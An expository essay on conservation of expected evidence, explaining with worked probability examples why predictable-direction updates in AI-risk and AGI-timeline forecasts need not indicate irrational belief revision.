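# Skewed Belief Updates and Conservation of Expected Evidence in AI Risk Estimates

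## What conservation of expected evidence requires and what it leaves free

Conservation of expected evidence is a rule of probability theory that relates a person's current beliefs to those they expect to hold later. If the person's beliefs are coherent, the probability they give a claim today equals the average of the probabilities they might give it after the next piece of evidence, each weighted by how likely they think they are to arrive at it.

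The rule comes up in arguments about AI because researchers and forecasters publish estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a ruin from which humanity never recovers) and then revise them. Some people's estimates move in the same direction month after month. The rule forbids a change that the person could foresee *on average*, but not one whose direction they could merely guess. It therefore supports a narrower charge than the one a critic may make, that steady movement proves bad reasoning because no coherent person can foresee their own change of mind.

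### Credence, evidence and updating

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two norms that most philosophers who work with credences accept. The first is that a person's credences at any one time should be coherent. This means that if the ways the world might be are divided into possibilities, exactly one of which is real, the credences in them are never negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any claim is the total for the possibilities in which the claim is true.

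The other norm, conditionalization, covers how credences should change when evidence arrives. The person sets their credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again, so any two surviving possibilities keep the same ratio. The evidence has to be everything the person learned, a condition that *Conditionalization*, an entry written for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, includes in its statement of the norm. The credence before the evidence is the prior, the credence after it is the posterior, and the difference between them, in percentage points, is the update.

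Suppose a woman wants to buy a house and has a credence of 10% that its foundations are bad. She is about to send in a surveyor, who will either report a crack or report none. Her credences amount to a picture of 1,000 houses that all look the same to her:

| | Surveyor reports a crack | Surveyor reports no crack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad foundations | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound foundations | 140 | 760 | 900 |
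| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If the surveyor tells her there is a crack, she strikes out the right-hand column of 800 houses. Of the 200 left, 60 have bad foundations, so her credence rises to 30%. If the surveyor reports no crack, she strikes out the 200 instead. Of the 800 left, 40 have bad foundations, so her credence falls to 5%.

### Deriving the rule

H is the hypothesis (bad foundations) and E is the observation (a crack). P(H | E) is the credence in H supposing that E is true, defined as P(H and E) divided by P(E).

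H can be true in only two ways, together with E or without it:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

By the definition just given, P(H and E) equals P(H | E) × P(E), and the same goes for not-E. So:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

For the house buyer, 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. The proof only takes counting, because the 100 bad houses are the 60 with a reported crack plus the 40 without.

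The right side of the equation is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the observation that leads to it. An update is a posterior minus P(H), so the average update is zero. With more than two possible observations E₁, E₂, E₃, …, the sum has one term for each.

Therefore, if E would raise the credence, not-E must lower it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the blog post that named the rule, illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a virtuous one, because they held that witches dissemble. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. If both possible observations raise an accuser's credence, the average of the posteriors is higher than the prior, and the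 accuser is incoherent. Yudkowsky concludes that people can seek evidence only to test a theory, not to confirm it.

The mathematics is much older than the name, and statisticians call it the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. Philosophers have a closely related principle, the reflection principle, which Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, traces to work by Michael Goldstein in 1983 and Bas van Fraassen in 1984. Yudkowsky's post covers the lopsided case, saying that a strong chance of seeing weak evidence one way must be balanced by "a weak expectation of seeing strong evidence in the other direction". Readers who think the post rules out any predictable direction of update have overlooked that sentence and the words "on average", which appear more than once in the post.

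### Many periods

The same reasoning applies each month as new evidence arrives. Let cₜ be a person's credence in a fixed claim at the end of month t. Given everything the person knows at that point, the expected value of cₜ₊₁ must equal cₜ. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

The property also holds over longer periods. As seen in January, the possible February credences average to the January credence. Each possible February credence is the average of the March credences that could follow it, so the possible March credences also average to the January credence, and the same holds for each month through December. If the person will eventually learn the answer for certain, their credence will end at 0 or 1. The average of those final values is the probability of ending at 1, so that probability equals today's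 credence.

All these averages use the person's *own* credences as weights. A builder who knows that the foundations are sound would expect the buyer's credence to fall, on average, from 10% to about 8.9%. A builder who knows that they are bad would expect it to rise, on average, to 20%. Neither expectation shows that the buyer has made a mistake. She doesn't know what the builders know, and when she weights the two cases by her own credences of 90% and 10%, the average is still 10%.

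### The average, the likely direction and the shape

People who argue over a trend in someone's credence often fail to distinguish the average of the possible updates, the probable direction of the next one, and the shape of the whole distribution. Coherence fixes only the average. It rules out mean drift, which is a non-zero average update that the person could foresee from what they already know.

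Conservation of expected evidence allows an update to be more likely in one direction than the other. Before the surveyor sets out, the buyer can be 80% sure that her credence will fall. The distribution of possible updates can also take different shapes. Hers is skewed, with a likely fall of 5 points and an unlikely rise of 20. Another survey might have offered her equal chances of going up or down by 5 points, or many possible results, each with a different posterior.

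Fair gambling has the same feature. Imagine a roulette wheel with 36 numbers and no zero, where a winning one-chip bet returns 36 chips, including the stake. A gambler who puts one chip on each of 35 numbers gains one chip on 35 spins out of 36, on average, and loses 35 chips on the other. The game is fair because the expected gain is zero, even though the gambler can be 97% confident of coming out ahead on the next spin.

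The rule is often summarized as saying that anyone who can foresee the direction of their next update should make it now, which is right only if "direction" means that of the average change rather than the most likely one. Suppose the buyer reasons that she will probably end up at 5% and so moves to 5% today. She has learned nothing new about the house or the surveyor, so there is still a 20% chance that the surveyor finds a crack, which would take her to 30%, and an 80% chance of a clean report, which would leave her at 5%. Her possible posteriors still average 10%, so by moving to 5% she has created an expected upward drift, which she was trying to avoid.

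With two possible outcomes, a short formula gives the exact balance. Let q be the probability of a rise and d the size of the fall that happens otherwise. The average update is q × (rise) − (1 − q) × d. Setting it to zero gives:

rise = d × (1 − q) / q

The table applies this to a fall of one percentage point for a person who starts at 10%. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of the rare observation, which is how many times more probable that observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. This ratio multiplies the odds on the claim, so it measures how strong the rare evidence has to be.

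| Probability of the rise (q) | Rise that balances a one-point fall | Where a credence of 10% lands | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 11% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 4 points | 14% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9 points | 19% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 19 points | 29% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 49 points | 59% | 13 |
| 1% | 99 points | impossible (109%) | none |

The bottom row shows a limit on this freedom. A person at 10% can't be 99% sure of dropping a full percentage point, because even a rise to 100% in the remaining 1% of cases wouldn't offset the drop. The largest drop they can expect with that confidence is about nine-tenths of a point. Such limits also apply to how far a credence can be expected to move over many periods. Within them, a coherent person can be as sure as they like of the direction.

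### Any spread with the right average can come from evidence

Coherent updating implies that the expected change in belief is zero. The converse also holds, and it matters more for judging other people's numbers. For any set of posteriors whose weighted average is the prior, some possible source of evidence would produce those posteriors, with those weights, in someone who updates by Bayes' rule.

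The proof builds the source. Let p be the prior, strictly between 0 and 1. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the chosen posteriors and w₁, w₂ and so on their weights, which sum to 1 and satisfy Σ wᵢcᵢ = p. Now imagine a device that emits one of several signals s₁, s₂ and so on, with these probabilities:

P(sᵢ | H) = wᵢcᵢ / p

P(sᵢ | not-H) = wᵢ(1 − cᵢ) / (1 − p)

These are proper probabilities because the top line sums to p/p = 1 and the bottom line to (1 − p)/(1 − p) = 1. The overall chance of signal sᵢ is the intended weight, p × wᵢcᵢ/p + (1 − p) × wᵢ(1 − cᵢ)/(1 − p) = wᵢcᵢ + wᵢ(1 − cᵢ) = wᵢ. The posterior after sᵢ is also the intended one, P(H and sᵢ)/P(sᵢ) = wᵢcᵢ/wᵢ = cᵢ.

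Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) gives the same construction in a more general form. It calls a distribution of posteriors "Bayes plausible" if its mean equals the prior, and shows that Bayesian rationality imposes no other restriction on it. The leading example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction. The judge starts with a credence of 30% that the defendant is guilty and convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order), but he must by law report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

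The judge never convicts without an investigation, and she convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always uncovers the truth. The prosecutor's best design returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so 60 get a "guilty" result, and half of those 60 are innocent. The judge's credence in guilt is exactly 50% for each of the 60, which is enough for her to convict, and it drops to zero for the other 40. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

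The formulas above give the prosecutor's design. The posteriors are 50% and 0%, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the chance of a "guilty" result for an innocent defendant is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7. The average posterior is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, equal to the prior. The prosecutor chose the likely direction and the shape of a rational judge's updates, in full view of the judge, but could not change their average. He gains because the judge convicts once credence reaches a threshold, so a prosecutor whose reward rose linearly with the judge's credence would have gained nothing.

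The converse also holds over many periods: any martingale that stays between 0 and 1 up to a final date, however lopsided its path, could be the sequence of someone's coherent credences. Campbell and Engelund (2026), in *Embedding Martingale Diffusions as Binary Posteriors in Sequential Inference*, recall a short argument for this. Suppose that, once the martingale reaches its final value, a chance device makes H true with probability equal to that value. At any earlier date, the credence in H of someone who has watched the sequence so far is the expected final value given what they have seen, which in a martingale equals the current value.

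Huttegger extends the result to learning that nobody can put into words, as when a person finishes a month of reading with a new credence but can't say what they learned. Huttegger proves that a prior and a set of possible posteriors fit some model of conditioning if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors. A forecaster who can't name the evidence is therefore still bound by the rule. But a bystander who sees only the one posterior that came about can check very little. By an older theorem of Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, which Huttegger restates, a single shift among finitely many possibilities fits conditioning as long as nothing goes from zero probability to a positive one. A jump from 10% to 90% meets this condition, and so does a slide from 10% to 9%. Whether the forecaster broke the rule depends on how the actual posterior relates to the ones that didn't happen.

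The construction shows that some evidence would justify a given pattern of updates, but a real person may have seen very different evidence, so it doesn't establish that anyone's actual updates were justified. Campbell and Engelund make a similar complaint about the short argument, which proves that a representation exists without addressing what an observer would see.

### What the rule assumes

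The derivation assumes that the weights and the posteriors come from one coherent set of credences. It also assumes a single claim, which Yudkowsky calls a "fixed proposition". An estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe "within ten years" is about a different proposition each year, so it can change without any update. An estimate of the chance by a fixed date, such as 2100, doesn't have this problem.

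Conservation of expected evidence also assumes that people update by conditioning. P(H | E) is a person's current credence in H on the supposition that E is true, and only someone who conditions will hold that credence after seeing E. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases in which the two differ. In one, a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly, but knowing that you are about to take it is no reason to believe today that you can fly. In another, a diner eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten, but she shouldn't lower her credence that she is having spaghetti tonight to 10% while she is eating it.

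Briggs proves that present credence must match expected future credence for people who are certain that they will condition and that the evidence they come to accept will be true. Everyone else needs to correct for expected error. On the supposition that their later credence will be r, their credence now should be r minus the amount by which they expect r to exceed what the evidence supports. People who are nearly sure to condition should come close to following the uncorrected rule.

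Some faulty updates violate conservation of expected evidence, but others satisfy it. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) studies agents whose beliefs depart systematically from the correct posterior, including judges who neglect base rates. If the house buyer ignored her 10% prior and reasoned as though bad and sound foundations were equally common, a crack would take her to 79% and a clean report to 32%. Both possible reports would raise her credence, as with Spee's accusers. If she instead moved only halfway from 10% to the correct answer, she would reach 20% after a crack and 7.5% after a clean report. Her average credence would then be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 10%, so her updates would have no mean drift even though they were wrong.

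The last assumption is that exactly one of the listed possible observations will occur, so they can't overlap or leave gaps. Huttegger discusses an overlapping case in which the person approaching you is either an old friend, whom you would recognise, or a stranger, in which case you can't tell who it is. Suppose you start at 50% for "friend" and condition on what you learn. You go to 100% if it is the friend and stay at 50% if it is a stranger, an average of 75%. Huttegger doubts that such a set-up counts as learning, partly because an inquirer could use it to get only welcome news, but grants that the reasons aren't decisive.

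A more common mistake is to leave out a possible outcome. Suppose the surveyor writes to the buyer only if there is a crack. If the buyer lists only the letters she might receive, the list has one entry, which raises her credence to 30%, so it looks as though evidence could only alarm her. She has left out the possibility that no letter arrives, which has a probability of 80% and should lower her credence to 5%. In AI risk, the equivalent of no letter is a quiet period, in which a rare and informative event, such as a serious loss of control over an AI system, does not occur. If the event is more likely in worlds that are heading for catastrophe, each quiet month is evidence against catastrophe, usually weak, and a coherent forecaster has to count it.

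## The view that a steady trend in someone's credence is a sign of error

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2007 post named conservation of expected evidence, has held people to a stricter standard than the rule does. In April 2022 he wrote that to be a slightly better Bayesian is to spend your life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He added that you jumped ahead of them years earlier so that your own beliefs could take "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". On this view, someone whose credence rises month after month is reasoning badly, because they could have predicted the rise and made the whole update at once.

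Rationalists, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, shorten the advice to "just update all the way". The post *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* gives the example of a person who slowly comes to take AI risk more seriously and never really meets any evidence against it.

### A complaint about AI forecasts

Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, quoted Yudkowsky's remark a month after he made it and objected that he had published no comparable forecasts of his own. Yudkowsky was criticizing Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and the public sees the median. One of its questions was when a "weakly general" AI would be publicly known, meaning a single system that could handle both language tests and game playing. The median date had just moved about five years closer, on evidence that Yudkowsky said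 hadn't moved him at all. He asked whether a Metaculus forecast of its own forecast three years later would be saner. On 12 May, after Google DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that did both kinds of task, the median moved closer by about as much again, and Yudkowsky posted that he "didn't update off this" either.

In the comments under Jotto999's post, Zack M. Davis suggested that the "6 years" in the original remark ran from 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion and Yudkowsky concluded that deep learning works, to 2022, when that year's models convinced the forecasters. If so, Yudkowsky was complaining that the forecasters were late, which could be true whether or not a good reasoner's beliefs follow a random walk.

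Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought the forecasters had updated late, because Gato only combined components that other researchers had already published. David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, disagreed. His main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build that combination of skills into one system, and he could still have had that doubt after reading every earlier paper. Gato resolved it, so he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026.

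Yudkowsky counted the second jump as a successful prediction, since his question in April had implied that the median would shift again. A commenter called artifex replied that this was too easy to predict with such a volatile number. On Metaculus's question about general AI, artifex gave an 80% chance that the median would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later. Both happened. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 that September, and later March 2038. These forecasts may have been flawed, but they weren't moving steadily in one direction.

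### The arguments for the view

The usual argument compares beliefs with market prices. If traders knew that a share would be worth more next week, they would bid it up today, so the price already reflects whatever they can foresee. Samuelson (2015), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, a reprint of a 1965 paper, derives a general result in which price changes are uncorrelated with earlier ones and the expected gain is zero. An essay on the website Edge applies the comparison to belief, arguing that changes of mind on big issues should ideally "approximate a random walk, like the stock market".

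Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), applied the argument to a real forecast. In two weeks, Metaculus's probability that Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by April 2022 had dropped from 69% to 14%, and almost every day it was lower than the day before. Alexander wrote that if a share price fell for twenty days in a row, someone would bet on a further fall by about the tenth day, which would stop the decline. Polymarket, where people trade, showed the same decline as Metaculus, which might lag because it mixes old forecasts with new ones. If every day brought a little more evidence that Russia was weak, he thought, people should have noticed after ten such days that the next would probably bring more, and lowered their estimates at once. He also considered that forecasters might be updating too slowly, or too quickly because Ukrainian propaganda was so good.

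*Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* makes a second argument, which doesn't rely on markets. It argues that if you can foresee how someone who thinks like you will come to a conclusion, you can reach it now, because whatever will persuade you later is already a reason. It quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, given a set of exercises he could foresee changing his mind, he would "just make that update now without the homework".

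The most rigorous argument uses bets. Suppose a woman has a credence of 40% in some claim. She thinks there is a 60% chance that her credence will be 36% next month and a 40% chance that it will be 61%, so on average she expects it to be 46%. Today she considers $40 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. A bookmaker buys a ticket from her at that price and plans to sell it back next month at whatever price she then considers fair. The bookmaker will either lose $4 or gain $21.

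The bookmaker can remove his risk with a side bet today. She will pay him $10 if her credence falls, and he will pay her $15 if it rises. She considers this fair, because 0.6 × $10 equals 0.4 × $15. The bookmaker then makes $6 whether her credence falls (−4 + 10) or rises (21 − 15). She has agreed only to bets she thought fair, yet she is certain to lose $6, one dollar for each point of expected drift in her credence.

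### The step that fails

The betting argument is sound and rules out mean drift. The other two arguments are also sound and rule out the same thing, provided "foresee" means foreseeing the average change. None of the three shows that a rise and a fall must be equally likely. The random-walk slogan implies this symmetry, but no theorem supports it.

If a candidate has a 99% chance of having won an election and the result comes out tomorrow, your credence that they won will almost certainly go up. It has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99, so the average change is zero. A bookmaker who pays you $99 for a ticket worth $100 if the candidate won will make a dollar 99 times in 100 and lose $99 the other time, so he has no guaranteed profit. Moving to 100% tonight in anticipation of the good news would create a drift, as the house buyer's early move to 5% did.

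News that settles a question moves a credence to 0% or 100%, so the possible rise and fall are equal only if the credence starts at 50%. From 99%, it can rise by one point or fall by 99. Even when each step is symmetrical, the endpoint can be predictable. If a credence starts at 99% and moves up or down one point at a time, with equal chances, until it reaches 0% or 100%, it ends at 100% in 99 cases out of 100.

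Real share prices can climb steadily too. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes a company whose shares trade at $100 when another firm announces that it will buy them at $200. The price jumps to about $170, then rises slowly towards $200 as the purchase date approaches, unless the deal collapses and the price drops back to about $100. A price of $170 implies that the deal is about 70% likely to go through. Someone who buys at that price has a 70% chance of gaining $30 and a 30% chance of losing $70, so their expected profit is zero. Samuelson's result does not require price changes to be symmetric.

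Alexander's short seller on day ten was in a similar position: he could expect a small gain on most days and a large loss if Kyiv fell. Alexander later added to his post a reader's comment making the general point that forecasts can have "story arcs" as long as the expected change is zero.

The Edge essay says that if its author believed he would assign a higher probability a year from now, he could raise it right away. This is correct only if "higher" means higher on average. The advice about skipping homework has the same limit. If everything you might learn from the exercises would lead you to the same conclusion, you should adopt it now. If they will only *probably* lead you to it, your present credence already includes that probability, and seeing the result still gives you new information.

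Applying the slogan to Metaculus was also a problem because the number that kept moving was a median date, and the rule covers probabilities and averages. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to general AI arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance to 2060, and will find out next year which is right. Her median is now 2060. Next year it will be either 2030 or 2060, with an average of 2048 when weighted by her credences. She therefore expects her median to move twelve years earlier on average, even though her credences are coherent. Her mean date is already 2048 and has no expected change.

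### All the way to where?

Someone who follows the advice to update all the way needs to know where the trend will end. One commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* doubts that anybody can know this until the updates have stopped. In the discussion under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, for example, a reader fitted a line to the site's forecasts for general AI, which had been getting earlier by 5.5 years for every year that passed, and extended it until the predicted arrival date was the same as the date of the forecast. That gave a date of 9 October 2025. When he used only the forecasts from 2022 onward, he got Halloween 2023, which passed without general AI. Another reader pointed out that the forecasts had been getting later throughout 2021, so anyone who extrapolated then would have updated in the wrong direction.

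Even when a trend comes from a mistake, the right correction may be to move your credence back. Suppose that your acquaintances announce one after another that they now believe some technical claim, and you can't assess the evidence yourself. Each announcement can reasonably move you a little. But if they are all relying on the same few findings, you may be counting those findings again each time, and by the tenth announcement you may have gone too far. Jumping to the apparent end of the trend would then increase your error. This example comes from another comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, and I think it is the most useful objection to the slogan, because it applies even when the critic is right that there is an error.

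The post acknowledges that the advice is sometimes right. If you doubt that AI is dangerous because of one specific obstacle, and someone shows that the obstacle doesn't exist, you shouldn't give up your doubt gradually.

### A trend as weak evidence of sluggishness

A more modest version of the view still holds. Many people update too slowly, moving only part of the way when evidence arrives and the rest later. If news should take a person from 50% to 70%, they may go to 60%, then 65%, then 67%, and an observer sees a trend where there should have been one jump. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, found that revisions tended to follow earlier ones in the same direction in 50 of 51 tests on economic and energy forecasts. Sound updating also produces trends, but if it does so less often, a trend should make an observer somewhat more suspicious of error.

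The likelihood ratio determines how strongly a steady trend suggests error. Suppose, for illustration, that a sluggish forecaster is twice as likely as a sound one to show the trend. An observer who already thought it 75% likely that the forecaster was sluggish had odds of 3:1, which double to 6:1, or 86%. An observer who thought it 10% likely had odds of 1:9, which become 2:9, or 18%. The first observer is now fairly confident, but mostly because of what they believed before seeing the trend. The lower starting point may be more accurate for Metaculus, since *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found little or no momentum across about 1,000 questions.

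Several trends would be stronger evidence than one. Three independent trends at 2:1 each multiply to 8:1, which would take the second observer from 10% to 47%. But trends on three questions about AI would rarely be independent, because the same news affects all of them.

A ratio of 2:1 can't be right for every kind of question. Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day, and the question is whether a zero will come up within ten days. A sound forecast starts at 65% and falls every day until a zero appears. In 35% of cases none does, and the forecast falls ten times in a row. A sluggish forecaster's number would fall ten times in the same cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1:1 and the trend is not evidence of sluggishness.

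By comparison, on a question that stays close to 50%, news may be equally likely to push the forecast either way. A sound forecaster will then make ten moves in the same direction about once in 512 attempts. If each of a sluggish forecaster's moves has a 70% chance of repeating the direction of the last, this will happen about once in 25. The likelihood ratio is now about 20:1, enough to raise the doubtful observer's credence that the forecaster is sluggish from 10% to 70%.

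The Kyiv forecast was between these cases, as it had a deadline but also responded to news from the war. *Ukraine 4 Prediction Market Movement Modeling*, a reply to Alexander, roughly separated the effects of the deadline and the news by comparing the forecast with a Metaculus question about who would control the city on 1 June. Assuming that Russia would not take Kyiv and then leave, the two forecasts on 3 March implied a 60% chance that the city would fall that month and, if it held out, a 30% chance that it would fall by June. By the middle of March these figures were 14% and 25%, so much of the steep fall in the first came from time running out. According to the reply, the second figure had moved too little given how badly the invasion was going, so it was better evidence of slow updating than the first, even though it showed hardly any trend.

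## The view that skewed updates are normal and often expected

The long decline in the Kyiv forecast puzzled Alexander because he expected a sound forecast to move both up and down. Lewis responds to both him and Yudkowsky in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. Lewis argues that most questions on forecasting sites have lopsided updates, so readers should usually expect a run of small moves in one direction, and such a run is poor evidence of irrationality. Demski (2019) had already made the main mathematical argument in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The post describes six errors, some of them Demski's own. The first, which it treats as the easy one, is the claim that you can't predict the direction of your next update.

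Neither of them disputes that the average update must be zero. They describe several ways a likely small move offsets an unlikely large one, and these don't always push a credence further in the direction it already leans.

### Laws, deadlines and long tails

Demski's example is a universal law that someone mostly believes. A single counterexample would destroy the belief, so every observation that isn't a counterexample has to strengthen it a little.

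Suppose a biologist is 90% sure that every species in a family of frogs is poisonous. She thinks that if she is wrong, each new species she tests has a one-in-five chance of being harmless. Her next test then has a 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, chance of finding a harmless species, which would reduce her credence to zero. If the species is poisonous, her credence rises to 0.9 / 0.98, or 91.8%. Ten poisonous species in a row would bring it to 98.8%.

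Demski says that a person can be as confident that their belief in the law will rise as they are in the law itself, and this confidence is the minimum. The biologist is 90% sure of the law but 98% sure that her next test will raise her credence, because a false law would also pass most tests.

Lewis's main example is the question with a deadline, such as whether a head of state will die, or a war break out, before a given date. Let h be the hazard, the chance that the event happens in the next period given that it hasn't happened yet, and suppose that h stays constant. With n periods left, the event fails to happen only if it misses all of them, so the credence is:

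cₙ = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

In the next period, either the event happens and the credence goes to 1, or nothing happens and the forecaster is left with one period fewer:

cₙ = h × 1 + (1 − h) × cₙ₋₁

Subtracting cₙ₋₁ from both sides gives the size of the fall after a quiet period:

cₙ − cₙ₋₁ = h × (1 − cₙ₋₁)

Each quiet period therefore lowers the credence from cₙ to cₙ₋₁, a fall of h × (1 − cₙ₋₁), where h is the hazard. If the event happens instead, the credence rises by 1 − cₙ, which equals (1 − h) × (1 − cₙ₋₁). The rise times its probability, h, and the fall times its probability, 1 − h, both equal h × (1 − h) × (1 − cₙ₋₁), so the expected change is zero.

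With a hazard of 1% a month and a year to go, the credence starts at 11.4%. It falls to 10.5% after one quiet month, 5.9% after six, and zero after twelve. In 89% of such years, it falls every month. Lewis compares this to a financial option, which gives its owner the right to trade at a set price until a set date and tends to lose value as that date approaches.

A forecaster who tries to get ahead of the trend by forecasting zero in January will be wrong in 11% of years. Lewis adds that such a forecaster can still look impressive. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% on ten questions, and a bolder forecaster with no extra knowledge gives 99% on all of them. Nine of the ten events happen. If the crowd's forecasts for those nine rose towards 100% along the way, the bold forecaster can point to nine times the crowd moved towards the bolder forecast. But the error on the tenth question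 outweighs the gains on the other nine. The bold forecaster's Brier score, which measures squared error (lower is better), is 0.196, and the crowd's is 0.180. Having been ahead of other people's updates, as Yudkowsky said he was, is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the misses are also counted.

Updates about when an event will happen are as skewed as updates about whether it will happen by a deadline. Lewis considers the objection that the deadline creates the whole effect, and answers that skew is much more general, with the time until an event as one example. If an event that hasn't happened yet has a 1% chance of happening each month, the average wait is 100 months. After a month without the event, the average wait is still 100 months, so the expected date has moved one month later. If the event had happened that month, the expected date would have moved 99 months earlier.

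Waiting times are one of many quantities that have a minimum and a long upper tail. Lewis's example is the value of a young start-up, which will most likely be zero but may be enormous. An investor might give a start-up a 2% chance of being worth $500 million and otherwise expect it to be worth nothing, for an expected value of $10 million. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the first year goes well enough to raise the 2% to 11%. Otherwise, it will fall to 1%. Her valuation therefore has a 90% chance of halving to $5 million and a 10% chance of rising to $55 million, which averages to $10 million. A minimum doesn't guarantee skew, though. Lewis points out that height can't be negative, yet women's heights are spread almost evenly around the average.

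### Favourites, and a bus that doesn't come

Lewis also sees skew in cases without a rare event or a long tail. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Polls a week before a vote predict the result better than polls five months before, so forecasters could expect their later forecasts to be more accurate, even though the passage of time alone would not reveal the winner. If Macron was going to win, which was the more likely outcome, a more accurate forecast would be a higher one. In Lewis's illustration, good news for Macron raises the forecast from 60% to 63%, while bad news, being more surprising, lowers it to 54%.

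Good news must be twice as likely as bad for those two numbers to average 60%. Macron's lead can't account for that. If the news is equally accurate whichever candidate is going to win, the chance of good news for a 60% favourite can't exceed 60%, even when the news is never wrong. By Bayes' rule, Lewis's figures require good news to arrive 70% of the time if Macron is going to win and 62% of the time if he is going to lose. That could easily happen in a campaign where most weeks go smoothly for the president and a scandal would do great damage, but the skew would then come mostly from the possible scandal, which is another rare event.

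A favourite's lead alone skews the updates much less. Suppose each piece of news independently points to the true winner 55% of the time. The chance that the next piece favours Macron is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 51%. The chance that the forecast is above its initial 60% is 54% after 25 pieces and 57% after 101, and that chance reaches 60% only when the result is known. So Lewis is right that the favourite's forecast will probably end higher than it began, but in a case like this nobody could predict the direction of the next move much better than by tossing a coin.

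Lewis sums up the argument as "your current credence governs the bias in its expected future updates". This holds for the final credence, once the truth is known, but it can fail for every step before that. In the die example from the discussion of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, the forecast that a ten-sided die will roll a zero starts at 65%, yet it has a 90% chance of falling on each day before the last. That chance is the same above and below 50%, as the forecast drops from 52% to 47% to 41%. Lewis also allows for exceptions. If someone expects Macron to win despite a weak economy, the next piece of economic news will probably count against him.

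A reader made a similar objection to Demski, worrying that the universal law would make people think that certainty usually leads to more certainty. The reader's counterexample was someone at a bus stop who is confident of arriving on time because the buses are reliable, though they come only once an hour. Each minute without a bus is evidence that something has gone wrong. In any given minute, the person's high credence will probably fall a little, but there is a small chance that the bus will appear and the credence will jump up.

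Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, had worked out a numerical version of this case. A tourist reaches a bus stop at 11:30 at night, knowing that 60% of the city's routes still run at that hour. If her route does, one bus will come before midnight, and it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals. One student who solved the problem reasoned with ten equally likely slots, six for the intervals and four for "no bus". Every five minutes without a bus removes one of the six interval slots.

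| Time, with no bus so far | Chance of a bus before midnight | Chance of a bus in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | 6/10 = 60% | 1/10 = 10% |
| 11:35 | 5/9 = 56% | 1/9 = 11% |
| 11:45 | 3/7 = 43% | 1/7 = 14% |
| 11:55 | 1/5 = 20% | 1/5 = 20% |

In the first five minutes there is a 10% chance of a 40-point rise and a 90% chance of a 4.4-point fall, which balance. The last two columns move in opposite directions. As the street stays empty, the tourist can coherently grow steadily less hopeful about the bus while becoming more inclined to watch the road.

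### Whether real people get the slope right

A coherent person would show these trends, but the trends people actually show may not have the right size. Falk and her colleagues gave 61 students two versions each of the bus problem or an equivalent problem about searching a desk's drawers for a letter. None of the students who had to give numbers got all three right. In 43 of the 122 answers, students ignored the lack of success so far and assumed that the overall chance stayed the same however long the search or wait had gone on. In another 38, they gave it too much weight. They assumed that the chance for each remaining drawer or interval stayed the same, which makes the overall chance fall too fast, to 50%, 30% and 10% for the bus. Falk and her colleagues then tried teaching the idea with a problem about a desk with two locked drawers. Many people solved it, but none of the 163 who went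 on to the bus problem got that one right.

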